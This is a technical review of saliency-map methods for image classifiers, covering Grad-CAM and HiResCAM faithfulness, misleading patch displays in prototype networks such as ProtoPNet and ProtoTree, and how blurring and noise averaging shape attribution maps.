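The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, HiResCAM gives 6 and −2, which add up to the class score. Draelos and Carin prove that the scores add up this way, apart from a constant, for any network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of the cells plus that constant, the gradient of each cell is its weight, and HiResCAM's scores are the terms of the sum. With several fully connected layers, neither method has this guarantee.

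Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, because global averaging gives every position in a channel the same gradient. The maps differ in networks like VGG-16, where each position has its own weights in the next layer.

To compare the two methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global averaging. They report that the distance between a map and the locations the model used was exactly 0 for HiResCAM and ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and network. The zeros follow from the proof, which identifies those locations with HiResCAM's own output, so they aren't an experimental finding. The comparison by crowd workers is more informative. They judged 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made which, and for most classes they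 found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% for ResNet-34. Its maps therefore looked better even though they departed from the network's computation. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object can't test an explanation, because if a network recognises boats by the water, a correct map highlights the water.

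### A network cut off from the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied the effect of the single weight in networks that they had partly disconnected. Their theorem concerns a small untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the highest value in each small block) and one linear layer. They set the linear weights for the lower half of the pooled grid to zero, so the lower half of the image can't affect the output, apart from a narrow band at the border. They draw all the other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

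$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{GC}_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the activation maps, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m_{ij}$ is the patch of pixels that the filters cover at position $(i, j)$. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black. It is also the same for the connected and disconnected halves, since it depends on position only through the brightness of the patch.

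In an untrained network, the weight that Grad-CAM gives to an activation map is as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum in any cell is zero on average. The ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, which raises the average above zero. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM cannot distinguish a connected cell from a disconnected one, but it does not show how often this matters after training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but name the focus on initialization as the main limitation of their analysis.

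Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore also trained a larger network, a VGG-16 without its last pooling layer, so that the final activation maps have 14×14 cells. They permanently set to zero the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of cells to the rest of the network. The top five rows still depend on some pixels below the area they cover. By tracing the receptive fields, the researchers found that only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no path to the output. The network classified 66.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly, against 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights, so it is a realistic classifier.

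The test images have an animal in the dead strip and another of the same kind above it. There are two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, Taimeskhanov and colleagues joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For STACK-GEN, they asked an image generator for pictures of one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results, which avoids the visible seam. They then divided the norm of the enlarged map inside the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map:

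| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each percentage is the square root of the strip's share of the map's squared values, not the strip's share of attribution mass. All of these values should have been zero. A completely flat map would score 49%, the square root of 0.24, and EigenCAM did no better than that. A map with Grad-CAM's score of 22.7% has about 5% of its squared values in the strip. The results also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

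Running the network more times doesn't help if the extra runs only set the weight of each activation map. Ablation-CAM switches off one map at a time and measures the drop in the class score. Score-CAM masks the image with each map in turn and runs the network on the result. Both use many extra runs to choose the weights but then, like Grad-CAM, apply each weight to a whole map, including the cells that the network ignores. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov et al., 2025) repeats the theorem and the table unchanged.

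### Unused cells and unused pixels

HiResCAM does not highlight the dead strip, because the gradient is zero in all nine disconnected rows of cells. But those nine rows cover much more than the strip's 54 rows of pixels. The enlarged map is zero from pixel row 89 to the bottom, which is 61% of the image, although the network can use everything down to row 170. The 82 rows from 89 to 170, or 37% of the image, therefore look unused whether or not the network used them.

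Receptive fields explain the gap. The lowest connected row of cells is centred near pixel row 72, and its receptive fields reach about 98 rows further down, but bilinear enlargement fades those cells out after 16 rows.

Grad-CAM's error in this experiment comes from the method itself. Its coarse map already has positive scores in cells that the network multiplies by zero, and any faithful enlargement would display them. HiResCAM's coarse map correctly gives those cells a score of zero. Its error comes from the overlay, which draws a cell's zero onto the pixels beneath it even though those pixels also feed cells higher up. The overlay creates false localization from correct scores because it implies that the pixels themselves contributed nothing.

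Draelos and Carin call the enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. These networks do preserve the rough layout, but the guarantee that HiResCAM highlights only locations the model used applies to cells. It extends to pixels only as far as each cell depends on the pixels under it. Drawing each score over its cell's whole receptive field would include every pixel the network used, but for ResNet-50 each score would then cover the entire photograph.

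### How prototype networks show their evidence

The overlay matters even more for networks whose designers present the picture as part of the model's reasoning. Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced the best known, ProtoPNet, in 2019. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with *prototypes*, learned examples such as the head of a blue jay. To explain a decision, it shows the matching patches side by side.

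A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid, often 7×7, with a list of numbers $z_{hw}$ in each cell. ProtoPNet compares every cell with every prototype $p$, a list of the same length:

$$s_{hw} = \log\frac{\lVert z_{hw} - p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z_{hw} - p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The score is high where the cell is close to the prototype, and the grid of scores is called a similarity map. The network keeps only the highest score for each prototype and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these maxima. After the main training, the program replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a training photograph, so every prototype can be traced to a real photograph. ProtoTree, a later design, uses the similarity $e^{-\lVert z_{hw} - p\rVert^2}$ and passes the highest scores through a decision tree.

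Up to this point the explanation follows the computation exactly, because a particular cell won and its score entered the decision. To show the match to a reader, the program then has to choose some pixels. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) describes how ProtoPNet and ProtoTree do this. ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map by cubic interpolation and crops it at the 95th percentile. For a 224-pixel photograph, that leaves about 2,500 pixels, or two and a half cells, however broad or narrow the match was. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that ProtoPNet's code also computes the receptive fields but never uses them. ProtoTree sets every cell except the winner to zero before enlarging the map. Its highlighted spot therefore has the same shape in every photograph, except near the borders, and shows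 only which of the 49 cells won.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

To check these displays, Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened the pixels that a map ranked highest and measured how much of the similarity score remained at the winning cell. They blackened at most 2% of the image, about the area of one cell, because larger holes would make the photograph too unlike the training data.

They compared the built-in displays with two methods that trace the winning score back through the network: SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, and *prototypical relevance propagation*, or PRP, which Srishti Gautam and colleagues developed for ProtoPNet. PRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides an output among the values that produced it, one layer at a time. If a unit's value of 6 came from contributions of 4 and 2, a simple rule passes 4 and 2 to the layer below, so the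 total stays the same down to the pixels. PRP starts from the similarity score and adds a rule for the layer that computes it. Unlike enlarging a coarse map, this procedure uses the network's weights to reach the pixels.

A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), adds random maps as a baseline. The table gives the average share of the similarity score that remained as the black area grew from 0 to 2%, for patches in test photographs and networks built on ResNet-50. Lower is better:

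| Network and photographs | Built-in display | PRP | SmoothGrad × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds (cropped) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's display is hardly better than picking pixels at random. For the bird prototypes, as opposed to the test patches, the figures were 0.98 and 0.99. ProtoPNet's display does much better, at least on the bird photographs. Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped these to the bird, so even a patch in the wrong place is likely to hit something relevant.

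They also extended the deletion to 10% of the image, choosing the pixels with PRP. The similarity fell below a fifth of its original value after less than 2% of the image was deleted for ProtoPNet on ResNet-50, and after about 7% for ProtoTree. So although every cell can depend on every pixel, a match seems to depend mostly on fairly few of them. Part of the drop may be the network's response to black specks, since deleting random pixels lowered the similarity for ProtoPNet's bird prototypes to 0.77. But the comparison with random maps suggests that the relevant pixels exist and that ProtoTree's display misses most of them.

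### A bias that the model may not have

A misplaced patch can make a sound model seem to rely on the background. ProtoTree's explanations sometimes show a tree branch next to another tree branch, as if the network identified birds by their perches. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often patches were irrelevant. They took the top 2% of pixels in each map as the patch and called it irrelevant if less than 5% of it fell on the bird.

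ProtoTree's own display showed 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the test patches as irrelevant. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%, which for the prototypes means a single one. A developer who trusted the display would have concluded that the model relied on the background half the time, and might have retrained it to fix a fault it didn't have.

The estimate of how much apparent bias is false depends on which method replaces the built-in display. SmoothGrad multiplied by the input put 8.7% of the prototypes and 14.5% of the test patches off the bird. PRP gave a lower figure, and the evidence for preferring it is PRP's better deletion scores, since overlap with the bird can't decide between the two methods for the reason Draelos and Carin gave. PRP doesn't remove the apparent bias from every model. For a ProtoPNet built on VGG-19, it still marked 16.6% of the test patches as irrelevant,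 compared with 23.3% in the built-in display.

According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, Gautam's group showed that ProtoPNet's display can also hide a real bias, in which a network recognises a class by an artefact such as a watermark.

### Receptive fields as the picture

Carmichael and colleagues instead painted each cell's similarity over the cell's whole receptive field, keeping the highest value where fields overlap. They cut the networks short to keep the painted areas small. VGG-13, cut after its fourth pooling layer, has an average receptive field of 9.7% of the image and identified 75.3% of the birds correctly. VGG-19, cut after its fifth, has an average receptive field of 70.4% and identified 80.1% correctly. Keeping the painted areas small therefore lowered this design's accuracy by about five percentage points.

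They tested their maps by starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in the order each map ranked them. With the shortened VGG-13, the original similarity score returned after 13% of the pixels were restored using receptive-field maps and after 84% using enlarged maps. This test suits their method especially well, because restoring a cell's complete receptive field must restore its value exactly. On a shortened ResNet-18, PRP needed 25% of the pixels, against 97% for plain enlargement, but on a shortened ResNet-50 it needed 100%, against 98% for enlargement. PRP's lead in Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion test therefore doesn't hold for every network in this one. The two tests also measure different things, since deleting a few pixels may ruin a match even when restoring only those pixels wouldn't recreate it.

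*Keep the Faith* (2023), by another group, reached the same conclusion about ProtoPNet's display using Shapley values, which average the effect of a pixel or region over many combinations of the others. It reports that the Shapley values outperformed the display by a factor of more than 1,000 on a perturbation measure. A ratio that large probably means that the display's own score was close to zero, so it is weak evidence of how good the Shapley values are.

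### Changing the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) drew a box around the highlighted region, the top 10% of the enlarged similarity map. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps that each aimed to lower the prototype's similarity score. If the match depended only on pixels inside the box, neither the score nor the box could change.

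For ProtoPNet on ResNet-34, the highest similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. The old and new boxes differed by 24%, measured as 100% minus their intersection over union. With VGG-16, which has smaller receptive fields, similarity fell by only 7%, which is consistent with large receptive fields being part of the cause.

These figures describe a worst case, because an optimizer searched for the most damaging change. They show that pixels outside the box can alter the match, but not that those pixels determined it in the original photograph. Even under attack, ProtoPNet kept about three quarters of its similarity score. The attack results are weaker evidence against the display than Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion results for ProtoTree, but they rule out the claim that the box contains all the evidence.

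Sacha and colleagues then tried to make the networks fit their pictures. During training, they ran each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and penalized any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. The table gives the results on birds under the same kind of attack, without and with the best version of this training:

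| Network | Change in box | Loss of similarity | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 70.4% → 78.0% |

ProtoPNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76.5%. The penalty lengthened training by about 40%, but TesNet did best with the random rectangles alone. ProtoPool hardly improved, and its box still moved by 30%. Where the training works, the overlay becomes more accurate because the network has become more local. The drawing procedure is unchanged.

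### What newer prototype networks do

Many designers still treat the cell and the patch as the same thing. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes each grid position as a small region of the original image and cuts out patches on that basis. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) states that the best-matching cell "precisely localizes" the part in the input. *OPAL* (2026) calls the patch at the winning cell the "exact evidence" for a channel's contribution. That description is correct for the cell, because OPAL takes each channel's value from a single position, but the patch is a guess about which pixels produced that value. In neuroscience, *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) also treats cells this way. It predicts activity in areas of the visual brain from prototypes, enlarges an 8×8 map for each area, and interprets the result as showing where in the scene the relevant features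 lie.

Others have accepted the criticism. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) rejects cubic enlargement because it assumes that the network preserves spatial information, and uses PRP instead, citing Xu-Darme and colleagues. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) concede that a prototype's receptive field in current networks often covers the whole image, which makes even a better heat map hard to interpret. They use a segmentation program to divide the photograph into pieces, and their network processes a rectangular crop around each piece separately, producing one list of numbers per crop. When a prototype matches a crop, pixels outside that crop cannot have contributed to the match.

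This makes the claim about the region true by construction, although the segmentation program chooses the region and PRP is still needed to find the relevant pixels inside it. Accuracy depends heavily on the program. The network identified 73.0% of the birds with Segment Anything 2 but only 60.1% with SLIT. A ProtoPNet identified 68.6% when given photographs cropped to the bird and 63.5% when given whole photographs. Meinert and colleagues didn't tune the training for each model, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one design is better.

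Small receptive fields can also help find real faults. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) studies networks that first predict named features of a bird and then derive the species from them. One version uses BagNet-33, whose cells have receptive fields of 33 pixels and lie 8 pixels apart, so the highest cell for a feature can't depend on anything far from its position in the photograph. The audit compared these positions with the body parts that the features describe and found that networks could predict a feature correctly while responding to the wrong part, often the head. Training with instance-level labels reduced this bias. The small fields make a highlight on the head evidence about the network, whereas on an enlarged 7×7 map from a ResNet-50 it could have been an artefact of the overlay.

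## Smoothing: blurring, noise averaging and regularization

Grad-CAM produces fewer scores than a photograph has pixels. Plain gradients and integrated gradients score every pixel, but neighbouring scores often differ so much that the map looks like static. Smoothing turns the static into patches of similar colour. The term covers three different operations, which are blurring, noise averaging and regularization.

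*Blurring* averages neighbouring scores in the finished map. In a Gaussian blur, the weight that pixel $x$ gives to the score $A(y)$ falls with distance, more slowly for a larger $\sigma$:

$$B(x) = \sum_y G_\sigma(x-y)\,A(y), \qquad G_\sigma(u) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

*SmoothGrad* averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a gradient of zero at $x=2$. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 16% of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives a score of about 0.16. Blurring the map could not produce this score, because a function with a single input has no neighbouring scores to average.

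A *roughness penalty* is used in methods that search for a mask, a map of which pixels to keep. It worsens a mask's score as the differences between neighbouring values grow. The optimizer still tests every candidate mask on the network, so the penalty changes which mask it finds.

### Blobs from random numbers

Suppose a program fills a row of pixels with rolls of a die and then averages each pixel with its neighbours:

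| Scores | Eleven pixels from the middle of the row |
|---|---|
| Die rolls | 6, 2, 5, 5, 6, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 2 |
| Average over 3 pixels | 3.0, 4.3, 4.0, 5.3, 4.7, 3.3, 2.0, 1.3, 2.3, 2.3, 4.0 |
| Average over 5 pixels | 3.6, 3.8, 4.8, 4.2, 4.0, 3.4, 2.6, 2.2, 2.0, 3.0, 3.2 |

The bottom row has one broad hill and one valley, although the die rolls were unrelated to any photograph. Neighbouring averages are similar because they share most of their rolls.

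After a Gaussian blur of independent noise, the correlation between two pixels at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2/4\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 8$ pixels, the correlation is 0.78 at 8 pixels, 0.37 at 16 and 0.02 at 32. The blur turns the noise into blobs whose width is proportional to $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 8$, they are roughly as wide as one cell of a 7×7 map on a 224-pixel photograph, or about the size of a dog's ear in the photograph.

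The same blur divides the noise's standard deviation by $2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 28, so the blurred noise would look almost blank on the original colour scale. Min-max scaling then stretches it back over the full range, which makes the blobs bright.

### Blurring before or after taking magnitudes

If the scores along a row alternate between +1 and −1, a blur that gives each pixel a weight of 1/2 and its two neighbours 1/4 each reduces every score to 0. At a pixel with +1, for example, the result is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If the program takes magnitudes before blurring, every score becomes 1 and the blur leaves it at 1. The same scores can therefore make the region look irrelevant or uniformly important, depending on the order of the two steps.

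Both results can be right, depending on the question. A network that detects fine stripes might compute $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, which has these gradients. Brightening all four pixels equally leaves the output unchanged, which matches the zeros, but changing any single pixel alters it, which matches the ones.

If the photograph contains the stripes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, multiplying each input value by its gradient gives contributions in the same pattern, which the blur averages to 0.5 everywhere. This preserves the evidence that the stripes provided, which blurring the gradients erases.

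### Where the static comes from

The case for smoothing rests on the claim that much of the noise in attribution maps is an artefact. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced this noise to the network's downsampling layers. Max pooling sends the whole gradient back to the pixel that had the highest value in its block. A gradient of 4 arriving at a 2×2 block becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, whereas average pooling would turn it into 1, 1, 1, 1. Over several layers, max pooling produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

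Muzellec and colleagues found that fine detail in the gradient increased sharply at each such step in ResNet-50. The pattern was much the same in an untrained ResNet-50 and much weaker in a version with average pooling. In VGG-16, moving the pooling window one pixel at a time also reduced the fine detail. The architecture therefore creates much of this noise even without training.

The checkerboard is still the exact derivative, because a tiny change to a pixel that is not the maximum in its pooling window does not change the output. It is misleading only about larger changes, which could make a different pixel the maximum.

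Their remedy, FORGrad, removes spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the attribution method uses it. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off with the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 images, then evaluated it on another 1,280. The score is insertion minus deletion, where insertion is the average class probability as pixels are restored in the map's order, and deletion is the average as they are removed in that order.

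On ResNet-50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients, from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. The score for VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients over noisy copies, fell from 0.36 to 0.35. Grad-CAM scored 0.31. The gains were smaller on a vision transformer, as expected from the explanation, since it has no max pooling.

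Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether smoothness alone raises their score and found that it did not. Random maps with one Gaussian spot scored −0.018, the same pixels scattered over the image scored 0.041, and unfiltered gradients scored 0.189. Filtering hardly changed a second measure, μFidelity, which compares attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels. For plain gradients, μFidelity went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the small change to a bias in μFidelity, on which the scattered maps scored 0.310 and the smooth ones 0.140.

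In another test, they used gradients to predict the network's output on slightly altered images. Filtered gradients did nearly as well as complete ones and far better than shuffled gradients or zeros. This supports the claim that the fine detail carries little information, but only for the alterations they tried. If an alteration brightens every pixel equally, the prediction depends only on the sum of the gradient, which the filter preserves. The stripe detector's filtered gradient would therefore pass such a test even though the filter had removed all the detail the detector relies on.

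Filtering the gradient also helped more than filtering the finished map. That fits the example of the alternating scores, because a plain gradient map takes magnitudes as its last step, and opposite signs can't cancel after that.

### Grids with known irrelevant regions

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a test in which a random blob has no advantage. They joined four photographs into a 2×2 grid of 448×448 pixels, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For the class of photograph $x_i$, they measured the share of positive attribution that fell on it:

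$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

$A^+(p)$ is the score of pixel $p$ if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A perfect map gets 1 and a flat map 0.25.

In one version, GridPG, the network processes the whole grid. The correct attribution is then uncertain, because a dog in one corner may actually raise the score of another breed in the opposite corner. In DiFull, the network processes each photograph separately, and each output depends on only one photograph, so any attribution on the other three is false. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears. A third version, DiPart, keeps some connections near the borders and gave similar results. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method in each version, for VGG11 and ResNet-18.

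They also compared methods at the same layer. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, while gradient methods trace the output back to the pixels, which is harder. At the input, gradient methods did poorly on GridPG, with positive scores nearly as likely outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and input × gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead came from its easier task.

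On DiFull, the gradient methods were almost perfect at every layer, and Rao and colleagues attribute the small losses at later layers to upsampling. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, because it gives each activation map a single weight.

### What blurring added

Rao and colleagues then blurred the input-level maps with Gaussian kernels $K$ pixels wide, where $\sigma = K/4$. On VGG11, both integrated gradients and input × gradient located the right photograph better as the kernel grew. At $K = 257$, integrated gradients at the input outperformed Grad-CAM at the last layer. On ResNet-18, blurring helped integrated gradients similarly but did not systematically improve input × gradient.

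They also measured how well each method's localization scores tracked Grad-CAM's across images. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Map at the input | No blur | K = 17 | K = 33 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input × gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
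| Input × gradient, ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

A high correlation means that the two methods succeed and fail on the same images, even if their maps differ pixel by pixel.

Cancellation can explain how a blur improves localization. Suppose the scores alternate between +1.1 and −1 in the correct photograph and between +1 and −1.1 in the other three. The correct photograph then has 1.1/4.1, or 27%, of the positive attribution, barely more than the 25% it would get from a flat map. Away from the borders, the blur from the earlier example changes every pixel to +0.05 in the correct photograph and to −0.05 in the other three, so the correct photograph's share rises to 100%. The blur reveals a difference in average score that was already in the map and that pure noise would not contain.

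Rao and colleagues explain the gain in similar terms. In piecewise linear networks, the input × gradient scores add up to the output, apart from constants. If each part of the output depends mainly on a small area of the input, adding up the scores in that area recovers its contribution. A Gaussian blur computes a weighted version of this sum.

The argument also suggests why blurring doesn't help on ResNet-18, which, unlike VGG11, uses batch normalization. Batch normalization re-centres the values in a channel around zero, so the sign of an individual contribution becomes nearly arbitrary. The information about whether it counts for or against the class is in the constants that follow, which Input × gradient leaves out. When Rao and colleagues tested a VGG11 with batch normalization, blurring with the same kernel no longer helped, so blurring helps only if the signed scores add up to something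 meaningful.

The gains show that blurred integrated gradients can identify the right photograph in the grid, but not that they can locate a feature within it, such as a dog's ear. Each photograph is 224 pixels wide, and the most successful kernel was wider than that. The blur also spread attribution across the borders between photographs, which slightly lowered the scores on DiFull.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

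Rao and colleagues compared blurring with SmoothGrad, which they ran with 15 noisy copies per image and the best noise level between 1% and 30%. Blurring located the right photograph better on GridPG in every case except input × gradient on ResNet-18, even though SmoothGrad gets additional information about the model from extra runs of the network, which blurring doesn't need.

SmoothGrad's advantage may lie in stability. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) proved bounds on how much a map changes when the training data change. The bounds suggest that more noise makes SmoothGrad more stable. But more noise also moves the result further from the plain gradient, and experiments on standard image datasets confirmed this trade-off. That distance isn't necessarily an error, since the plain gradient misses contributions like the one at $x=2$. Stability also isn't evidence of accuracy,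 because a map that stayed the same whatever the training data would be perfectly stable.

### Penalizing rough masks

Roughness penalties have a stronger justification than appearance, according to Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. Their method searches for a mask $M$ that keeps the probability of label $a$ high when the pixels outside the mask come from another, randomly chosen image $\bar x$:

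$$\min_M\; \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[-\log f(\tilde x, a)\big] + \lambda_{TV}\,TV(M) + \lambda_1 \lVert M\rVert_1, \qquad \tilde x = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot \bar x$$

The last term keeps the mask small. The total variation, $TV$, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values. It is 3 for the row 0, 1, 0, 1 but only 1 for the row 0, 0, 1, 1. The program can also optimize a mask at a quarter of the resolution along each side, then enlarge it by bilinear interpolation.

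Without such limits, an optimizer can find a mask for almost any label, because the hidden pixels can themselves form a pattern that the network recognizes. This can happen even with the penalty. In one example, a network gave a photograph of a bird a "frog" probability of at most 1 in 100,000, but a mask raised the average "frog" probability to about 0.71.

Gupta and colleagues therefore evaluate two properties. *Completeness* asks whether the mask can justify the labels that the network considers likely, and *soundness* asks whether the method fails to justify the unlikely ones. (This is not the completeness of integrated gradients.) If $g$ is the average probability of a label as the program restores pixels in the mask's order on a grey background, and $f$ is its probability on the full image, then

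$$\alpha = \min(g/f,\, 1), \qquad \beta = \min(f/g,\, 1),$$

apart from small thresholds for negligible probabilities. For a photograph with a "desktop computer" probability of 0.13, a mask with a weak penalty reached $g = 0.29$, which gives a soundness of about 0.44. Ten times the penalty brought $g$ down to about 0.15 and soundness up to 0.89.

On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, they took the worst label for each image and averaged over 1,000 images:

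| Mask | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged 4×, penalty 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Enlarged 4×, penalty 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Full resolution, penalty 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Here both smoothing methods lower completeness by two or three points and raise soundness by about 20 points or more. Completeness fell further on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, where raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 lowered it from 0.92 to 0.77 while increasing soundness from 0.17 to 0.57.

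A theorem shows the same effect in a linear classifier, where each input element makes a positive or negative contribution. Someone free to pick elements can always choose only the negative ones and make the input appear to support the wrong label. Gupta and colleagues shuffle the elements and allow only unbroken runs. With high probability, any long enough run then contains a representative mixture and supports the right label. This result depends heavily on the shuffling, however. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the evidence for each animal is grouped together, so an unbroken region can support either label.

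Soundness also evaluates labels rather than locations. A competing method that returned the same mask for every label scored 0.84 as well, because it didn't search for masks that would justify the wrong labels. A penalty that stops the optimizer from drawing a frog with grey pixels removes a real fault, but soundness can't confirm that the remaining mask has the right outline.

### Recovered signal or manufactured coherence

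A good control for a smoothed map has to be just as smooth. The random spots of Muzellec and colleagues meet that condition, but they fall anywhere in the image, while photographed objects tend to be in the middle. Gupta and colleagues tried a fixed Gaussian in the centre, which does not depend on the photograph or the network. It scored 0.74 on insertion, the same as their own method. On crops from the corners of the photographs, the Gaussian's score fell to 0.62 and their method's to 0.64.

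Filtering a gradient may also raise its insertion score by grouping the top-ranked pixels into a patch, since a restored patch of dog is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), such scores depend on the size of the altered units and on what replaces them. A stricter control would blur the map of another photograph with the same kernel and subtract its score, much as Grabska-Barwińska did for unblurred maps. Similarly, brain-imaging researchers ask how large a cluster smoothed noise would produce.

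Computing a SmoothGrad map twice, with separate sets of noisy copies, can also help. If the same blob appears in both maps, it isn't left over from the random noise. It could still come from the pooling layers, which leave their pattern in both maps, so this check works best alongside a test on regions that cannot affect the output, as in DiFull.

Benchmarks don't always apply equal smoothing to the methods they compare. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a method called DAVE keeps its default Gaussian and bilateral filters, while others, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, run in their standard forms. This is fair to users, who will probably run the defaults, but it doesn't show whether DAVE's score comes from the method or its filters. Unequal smoothness can also confound randomization tests.

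### Two pipelines from 2026

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni et al., 2026) introduced ADAPT-CAM, a Grad-CAM-style method that estimates its settings separately for each image. ADAPT-CAM blurs the coarse map with $\sigma = 0.5$ cells before enlarging it, which on a 7×7 map equals 16 pixels of a 224-pixel photograph. If the enlargement is bilinear, only 38% of an isolated cell's attribution mass then stays within that cell, compared with 56% without the blur.

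Sahar and colleagues justify the blur by saying that their local contrast normalization and channel selection produce highly localized responses. In their formulas, though, both steps affect only the channel weights, and the final map is a weighted sum of the network's original activation maps. Any abrupt changes that the blur softens are therefore present in those activation maps.

They tested the pipeline with and without the blur on 250 images, using DenseNet-121. The blur raised insertion from 0.665 to 0.674 and lowered deletion, where lower is better, from 0.117 to 0.106. The gain in insertion is smaller than the standard error of 0.012 in their main experiment with 500 images, although comparing results on identical images can give a smaller error. Average Drop, the loss of confidence when the map masks the photograph, improved from 13.7% to 10.9%. This measure favours broad maps, because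 a map with the value 1 everywhere hides nothing and so has a drop of zero.

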